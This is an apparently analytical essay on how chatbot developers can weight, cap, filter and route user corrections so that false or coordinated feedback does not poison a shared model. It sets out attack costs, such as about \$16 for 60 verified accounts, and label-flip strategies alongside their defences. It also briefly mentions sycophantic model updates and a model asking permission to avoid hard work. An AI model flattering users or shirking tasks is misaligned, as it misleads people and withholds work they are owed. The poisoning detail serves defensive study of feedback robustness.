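Language models can review far more corrections than people can, and on average they agree with people fairly well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models, 165 online workers and other human annotators on text-labelling tasks from published research. The models' agreement with people closely tracked people's agreement with each other, and both fell on the same unreliable tasks. The online workers agreed with the other annotators less. In an older test by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 and people judged which of two answers better met a user's wishes. GPT-4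 agreed with people 57% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

These averages don't show whether AI reviewers make the same mistakes as each other. Three copies of one model with the same instructions probably do, which puts them close to the bottom row of the three-reviewer table. Models from different companies should be more independent, but they learn from much of the same text, so a misconception common online could affect them all.

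AI reviewers may also share errors with the model they are helping to correct. A reviewer from the same model family will often hold the same false belief and reject the correction because of it. Reviewers can share the model's preferences too. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently named a winner where people were divided, and marked models down for refusing unsafe requests or asking what the user meant.

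A company can measure how often its reviewers make the same mistakes by testing them on a few hundred corrections it has already checked by other means, such as running the code or consulting a reliable reference. If each of three reviewers approves 30% of the false corrections and their errors are independent, all three will approve about 2.7% of them. If all three approve 15% instead, the panel has lost much of its benefit, however good each reviewer looks alone.

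An AI reviewer that can run code or look up a source adds a different kind of evidence than one that only gives an opinion. Human reviewers working with it are most useful if they record their verdicts before seeing the AI's.

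## Weighting: how far one correction should move the model

Review reduces the doubt about a correction but rarely removes it. Even if three independent reviewers approve a correction on a heavily targeted subject, there may still be a 5% chance that it is false. The company then has to decide how much weight to give the correction in training, which controls how far one person's message changes the answers other people get.

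### A rule for setting the weight

The weight should depend on how likely the correction is to be sound, how many other users it applies to, and how much harm it would do if it were false. One way to combine these is

$$w_i=r_i\,\max\big(0,\;p_i-h_i(1-p_i)\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that correction $i$ is sound, and $r_i$ is the share of other users to whom it applies. The relative harm $h_i$ is the harm of training on the correction if it is false, divided by the benefit if it is sound, so $h_i=4$ means the harm would be four times the benefit. The part in brackets is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The rule also caps the total weight of one person's corrections on one topic at $c$. The rule is an illustration and doesn't describe any company's practice.

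Under this rule, a correction counts only if $p_i$ is greater than $h_i/(1+h_i)$. This threshold is 50% when $h_i$ is 1, 80% when $h_i$ is 4 and about 95% when $h_i$ is 20. The table uses invented numbers.

| Correction | $p$ | $r$ | $h$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice dates start with the year | 0.98 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| In Python, %M gives minutes (nobody has checked) | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
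| In Python, %M gives minutes (the company has run the code) | 0.99 | 1 | 2 | 0.97 |
| A drug is safe in pregnancy (three reviewers agree) | 0.95 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| A drug is safe in pregnancy (the medical literature confirms it) | 0.995 | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |

The date correction is almost certainly correct, but it gets little weight because few other projects use that format. The drug claim gets no weight until someone checks it against the literature, even though three people approved it. The rule depends on accurate estimates, so an attacker will look for subjects where the company overestimates $p$ or underestimates $h$.

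Two corrections with the same weight can still move the model by different amounts. DPO pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, so a correction has more effect when it reverses a strong preference than when it reinforces a weak one the model already has. The effect also depends on how different the two answers are. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a simplified model that scores answers from fixed features. In that model, swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes the pair's gradient by an amount proportional to the distance between the two answers' features. A false preference between two nearly identical answers therefore does little damage.

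### Capping one person's influence

Suppose one topic has drawn 100 genuine corrections, each from a different user, and 300 false ones from three accounts. Without a cap, 75% of the corrections are false. A cap of five per account, which the company can apply without knowing which corrections are false, leaves 15 false ones, or 13% of the 115 that count.

An attacker with 60 accounts can send five false corrections from each and bring the share back to 75%. Under the cap, the cost of the attack depends on the price of accounts. At the average American price of \$0.26 per text-message verification, 60 accounts cost about \$16.

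A cap of one would raise that to 300 accounts and \$78, without affecting any of the 100 genuine users. But it would discard most of the work of a pharmacist who had sent 20 good corrections. The company could raise the cap for people whose earlier corrections had passed a check, though this would also make their accounts worth more to a buyer.

Caps also matter when one honest party supplies most of the data, as a large customer might for a specialised coding assistant. The median that Kleine Buening and colleagues use to discourage exaggerated reports no longer does so if that party holds over half the weight. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, shows the harm this can do in small networks of hospitals that train a shared model. Each hospital trains on its own patients' records and sends the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines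 the changes.

Giving every contributor equal weight limits the harm a large one can do, but doesn't make up for the loss of its data. In one network that classifies skin lesions, a single centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so if the server weights each centre by its data, that centre alone determines the median. When Malkani made it send corrupted updates, the rules that depended on these weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy to the attack. Robust rules that counted every centre equally lost only 2 to 4 points to the attack, but another 7.5 to 10.4 because the largest centre's honest images were no longer available.

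### Differential privacy

A cap on the number of corrections is crude, since one correction can move the model much further than another. User-level differential privacy directly limits how much any one person's data can change the likely result of training. The main purpose of this limit is to hide whether a person's data was in the training set.

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes all of a certain user's records and the other includes none of them. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define the guarantee as

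$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible trained models. The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ limits one person's effect, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose the model would have a 1% chance of adopting a false claim without one user's feedback. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring $\delta$, that user can raise the chance to at most about 1.1%, because $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$.

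One way to limit each user's influence is to cap their contribution to each training step. The procedure draws a batch of $n$ users and averages each user's gradients separately. If a user's average is longer than a fixed length $C$, the procedure shortens it to $C$. It then sums the averages, adds random noise, and divides by $n$. No user can shift the step by more than $C/n$, however many corrections they sent.

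The guarantee weakens against groups because their privacy parameters add up. For $k$ people acting together, the multiplier is $e^{k\varepsilon}$:

| People acting together | Multiplier at $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Most they could raise a 1% chance to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 60 | 403 | No limit |

For 60 colluders, the simple bound is $e^6$, or about 400, and the allowance $\delta$ grows by a factor of about 3,800. This guarantee is too loose to give useful protection, though the real effect of 60 people may be much smaller, and Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for this type of training. Some weakening is unavoidable, because a model that no group could influence would learn nothing from its users. The definition doesn't distinguish 60 colluders from 60 doctors who have noticed the same mistake.

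Chua and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2 small, an older model with 125 million parameters, on emails from the Enron Corporation. The typical sender had two emails in the data, but one had 5,049. The table shows the model's perplexity on other emails. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Emails used per sender | No privacy noise | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
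|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 35.7 |
| At most 5 | 19.9 | 28.7 | 34.3 |
| At most 10 | 19.5 | 28.5 | 35.2 |

Without noise, lowering the cap from ten emails to five made little difference, while lowering it to two hurt the model noticeably. Adding noise hurt it far more, and $\varepsilon=0.1$ would require even more noise. The noise did much less harm on a collection of book summaries. With ten summaries per book, perplexity rose only from 25.6 without noise to 27.3 at $\varepsilon=1$. A company that mainly wants to stop a few accounts from dominating could therefore get much of the benefit from a moderate cap, and would need to add noise only if it also wanted the privacy guarantee.

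### Training that allows for false labels

Caps and privacy noise affect true and false corrections alike. Robust training methods are designed to reduce the effect of the false ones, often by finding labels that don't fit the rest of the data.

The simplest approach is trimming. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward to whichever share of the labels it can explain best:

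$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\max_{|S|=(1-\alpha)N}\;\sum_{i\in S}\log P_\theta(\text{label}_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $\alpha$ is the share to leave out and $S$ is the set of labels kept. With 1,000 labels and $\alpha=0.1$, the method keeps the 900 that agree best with a single reward function.

Trimming can backfire when most of the labels on a topic are false. In the cap example, 300 false corrections outnumber 100 genuine ones. If the false ones all make the same claim and the company trims a quarter of the total, it may keep all 300 and discard every genuine correction. If the company first applies the cap of five per account, only 15 false corrections remain against 100 genuine ones, and trimming is much more likely to remove the false ones. But if the 300 false corrections came from 60 accounts, they could all pass the cap, and trimming would make things worse.

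*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps every label but limits its influence. It allows each label its own error term and penalises these terms so that only a few are nonzero. A label's influence grows as the model's prediction moves further from it, but only up to a chosen limit, even if the label looks badly wrong.

In a test with no added false labels, Llama-2 7B was trained on two standard sets of human preferences. A judge model then compared its outputs with those of the version before preference training. The robust method raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. It treated 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as errors. Ordinary datasets evidently contain enough bad labels to make the method worthwhile even when nobody is attacking.

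The method's theoretical guarantee holds only if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that limit. In one test on a simulated running task, Bukharin and colleagues reversed a quarter of all labels, choosing the clearest comparisons. The robust method reached only 21% of the score achieved by training on the true reward, while the ordinary method reached 9%.

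Yang and colleagues designed their defence for deliberate attacks. It removes the pairs whose two answers differ most, because reversing their labels would do the most damage, and it doesn't try to identify which labels are false. They reversed 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons, which they describe as a stress test and not an estimate of real attacks, and measured how far the trained model was from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker had reversed the highest-impact pairs, removing them cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker was steering the model towards a chosen target, removing pairs cut the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118, compared with a version that used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model but kept all the pairs.

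The company also has to guess how many labels are false. If it guesses too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it guesses too high, it removes good data. The pairs it removes are also those where the model could learn the most from an honest correction. With smaller attacks, trimming and the penalty sometimes did more harm than the attack would have.

### Estimating whether each label is right

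Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, come closest to the illustrative rule, because they weight each label by the estimated probability that it is right. Let $q$ be the model's current probability that the answer someone chose really is the better one, and let $\eta$ be that person's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is right is then

$$w=\frac{q\,\eta}{q\,\eta+(1-q)(1-\eta)}$$

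Training weights the reported preference by $w$ and the opposite one by $1-w$. The method then sets each person's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels, and repeats. On data from 227 annotators, this raised AlpacaEval scores from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

The drawback is that the model's existing beliefs help to decide how much a correction counts. With this formula, the push on the model is proportional to $w-q$, while ordinary training would push in proportion to $1-q$:

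| Model's belief in the chosen answer, $q$ | Reliability, $\eta$ | $w$ | Push | Ordinary push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.98 |

In the last row, a reliable person corrects a model that is almost certain of its wrong answer, and the correction gets about a seventh of its usual influence. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make their method rely on the wrong labels, although they didn't see this happen with the models they tested. For factual corrections, the estimate of $p$ in the illustrative rule should therefore come from something other than the model, such as running the code or reading the literature.

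Reversing suspicious labels is riskier than ignoring them. When Ju and colleagues tested filters on simulated trolls, the error rate was 19% if they dropped each message whose label looked wrong, and 23% if they kept the message and reversed its label. Reversing worked better than dropping against trolls who gave every message the same label.

### The cost to honest minorities

Robust methods flag people who disagree with the rest, and some of those people are sincere. *RE-PO* assumes that each comparison has one true answer, so it treats a person with unusual tastes as an unreliable guide to what most people prefer. Each time they disagree, their reliability falls and their next label has less effect. In the table above, lowering a person's reliability from 0.9 to 0.6 cut the push from 0.49 to 0.07.

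*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for removing spammers from data on subjective questions. The methods were about equally good at identifying spammers, but some were far more likely than others to remove sincere annotators who disagreed. Most spammers gave labels much like those of good annotators, and spammers were often less random than sincere annotators. A company that uses these methods could therefore remove sincere dissenters while leaving many spammers in the data.

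In Malkani's hospital networks, several robust rules gave the least influence to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, which wasn't always the smallest. In the heart disease network, it was the smallest, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the data, but in the breast cancer and skin lesion networks, larger institutions tended to lose influence. For a chatbot, the users who send the most unusual corrections could be the most expert ones.

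The amount of disagreement to expect depends on the question. *CleanRM* (2026) contrasts cases where one answer breaks an explicit instruction, so the preference is clear, with cases where the answers trade practical help against empathy and both may be reasonable. Trimming makes sense for factual corrections, which usually have one right answer, as long as somebody checks a sample of what is removed. Trimming corrections about norms would delete the evidence that people disagree.

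### Where a correction should go

Much of this conflict arises because everyone shares one model. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, studied devices that train a model together and found that robustness and fairness compete when there is only one shared result. Their solution gives each device $k$ its own model $v_k$, which minimises

$$F_k(v_k)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k-w^*\rVert^2$$

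Here $F_k$ is the loss on that device's own data and $w^*$ is the shared model. If $\lambda$ is zero, each device learns only from its own data, and as $\lambda$ grows, the personal models approach the shared one. Across several datasets and attacks, this method improved average accuracy on honest devices by about 6 percentage points over the strongest robust alternative and made accuracy more even across devices. Li and colleagues worked with benchmark tasks, not chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to chatbots. Strict filtering for the shared model harms people with unusual needs less if they have their own versions.

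A chatbot's developer has at least three places to send a correction:

| Destination | What it needs first | Who is affected if it is wrong | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's memory or personal model | The user's word | Mainly that user | Delete the note or reset the model |
| The shared model, as a fact | A check against outside evidence | Everyone who asks | Retrain or restore an older version |
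| The written rules, as a proposal | A decision that someone can explain | Nobody until the company adopts it | Change the text, then retrain |

Memory is the best place for most intent corrections. A note such as "invoice dates: year-month-day" takes effect immediately, and the user can read or delete it. A personal model could pick up subtler preferences, but nobody can read what it has learned.

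Personal storage can still do harm. According to OpenAI, users' memories have in some cases made the effects of sycophancy worse, though the company has no evidence that they do so broadly. Storing a disputed fact can also hurt the user. If someone insists that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the assistant can remember that they believe this, but it shouldn't start treating the claim as true in their conversations.

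Once the company has confirmed a factual correction, such as what %M prints, the correction belongs in the shared model, and it no longer matters much whether one user reported it or a thousand. The company can write its own clear training examples and leave out the original conversation, which also removes any phrasing an attacker slipped in.

A correction that proposes a norm for everyone should go to the people who maintain the written rules for the model's behavior. OpenAI's version of these rules is the Model Spec, and the company uses agreement with it as one factor in setting training rewards. A correction sent to the maintainers has no training weight. It gives them a reason to consider a change, and similar corrections from many people raise the proposal's priority. If the company adopts the change, it then trains the model on examples of the new rule.

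Writing the rule down doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### Who should decide about norms

There is a good case for never letting norm corrections change the shared model automatically. Neither later events nor agreement between reviewers can show that such a correction was right. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that a narrow lesson about conduct can spread to unrelated conversations. By contrast, people can read and argue about a written proposal before it changes anything, and they can easily withdraw it.

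The obvious objection is that this leaves the model's values to the developer. A few employees would decide how an assistant treats millions of people, and their employer profits from some rules more than others. Corrections are one of the few ways ordinary users can influence the model, and a company that sends every correction to a committee could ignore the ones it dislikes.

But automatic training leaves the developer in charge too, because its staff decide which messages count as corrections, whom to trust, how much to trim and how much harm a mistake would do. These choices affect the result as much as the corrections do, and outsiders can't see them. The people who correct a chatbot are also a poor sample of those it affects. Campaigners have more reason to send corrections than contented users do, and people who don't use the chatbot can't send any.

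This answers only part of the objection. Closing the automatic route takes away a form of user influence, however distorted, and a committee doesn't replace it unless the company has to respond to what users say. The company could publish each proposal with the number of corrections for and against it, consult a randomly chosen panel of users with differing views, and explain any refusal. Users still wouldn't have the final word, but they would know when the company had overruled them.

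"Never" is also too strong when a user reports that the model broke an existing rule. If the assistant is already required to leave other files alone, the complaint "you rewrote a file I didn't ask you to touch" is a factual claim that can be checked against the session record. A confirmed breach can go into training like any other checked fact, because only corrections that would change a rule need a decision about values.

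The hardest problem is that norms can also enter through intent corrections. A user who asks for gentler criticism is describing a personal taste. But if the company trains the shared model on a million such requests, it changes how the assistant criticises everyone, even though no one has proposed a rule. A company that wants to keep norms out of automatic training therefore has to watch for changes in the model's general behaviour, whatever the corrections were supposed to be about.

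### Delay, testing and rollback

A company can hold corrections for a few weeks before training on them. During that time it may discover that several accounts belong to one person, or that the user has undone the edit. Delay also makes attacks harder to refine, since an attacker who has to wait a month to see whether a false claim worked can't run many experiments. But true corrections arrive late too, so the company may want a faster route for fixing dangerous errors it has already confirmed.

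Before release, the company should run held-out behavioural tests, which are tests not used for training or for choosing the weights. These should include questions about each corrected subject, worded in several ways, and questions about neighbouring subjects that the update should have left alone. The company should also test unrelated questions that mention the corrected subject in passing, since some damaged models go wrong only when such a cue appears.

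A test score alone doesn't show what caused a change. In Malkani's experiments, each attack had a matching run that left out the attacking hospital and kept everything else as similar as possible, including the order in which the remaining hospitals processed their records. A company could do the same by training a second copy of its model without the latest batch of corrections. If the two models differ on questions about a medicine, the batch is the likely reason.

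Detecting a rare fault takes a large test. If a model misbehaves in 2% of a certain kind of conversation, the company needs about 150 of those conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Ordinary spot checks would catch such a rare fault only by luck, so the tests should concentrate on the subjects where corrections have changed the model most.

Next, the company can release the model to a small share of users and wait before releasing it more widely. This will reveal faults that users notice, such as broken code, but probably not flattery or plausible false claims. The company should decide in advance which results would stop the release, because a team that has worked on an update for months will find reasons to continue.

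If something goes wrong, the company can restore the previous version and train again without the suspect corrections. Smaller batches leave fewer good corrections to redo. Notes saved to a user's memory survive a rollback because they are stored outside the model. A personal model might need retraining, because the shared model it starts from has changed.

### Three corrections from start to finish

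A user tells the coding assistant, "Wrong date format, it should be year-month-day." The assistant fixes the function and saves a note for this project, which is all the user needs. The broader lesson, to match the format in the surrounding files, applies to almost everyone, so it gets a much higher weight than the 0.05 for the format itself, subject to the cap. The tests before release include projects that put the day first, to check that the model hasn't learned to write every date year-first.

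Another user points out that the assistant used %M for the month in Python, where it means minutes. The company runs the code, confirms the mistake and gives the correction a weight of 0.97. If a campaign of 300 messages claims the opposite, the same check reduces their weight to zero, however many accounts they come from. The company writes its own examples and holds them for the next batch. Its tests include Java, whose standard date patterns use M for the month and m for minutes, because an update that taught the model "M means minutes" would cause errors in its Java code while fixing the Python mistake.

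A third user writes, "Don't rewrite files I didn't ask you to touch." The assistant remembers this for that user immediately. Before applying it to everyone else, the company checks whether its written rules already include it. If they don't, the company adds the correction to a proposal, along with complaints that the assistant changed a function in one file without fixing the code in another file that depended on it. The people responsible for the rules might settle on "ask before changing other files, unless the requested change won't work otherwise." The company would then train the model on examples of both situations, release it to a few users, and track how often it asks permission, because asking is also an easy way to avoid difficult work.
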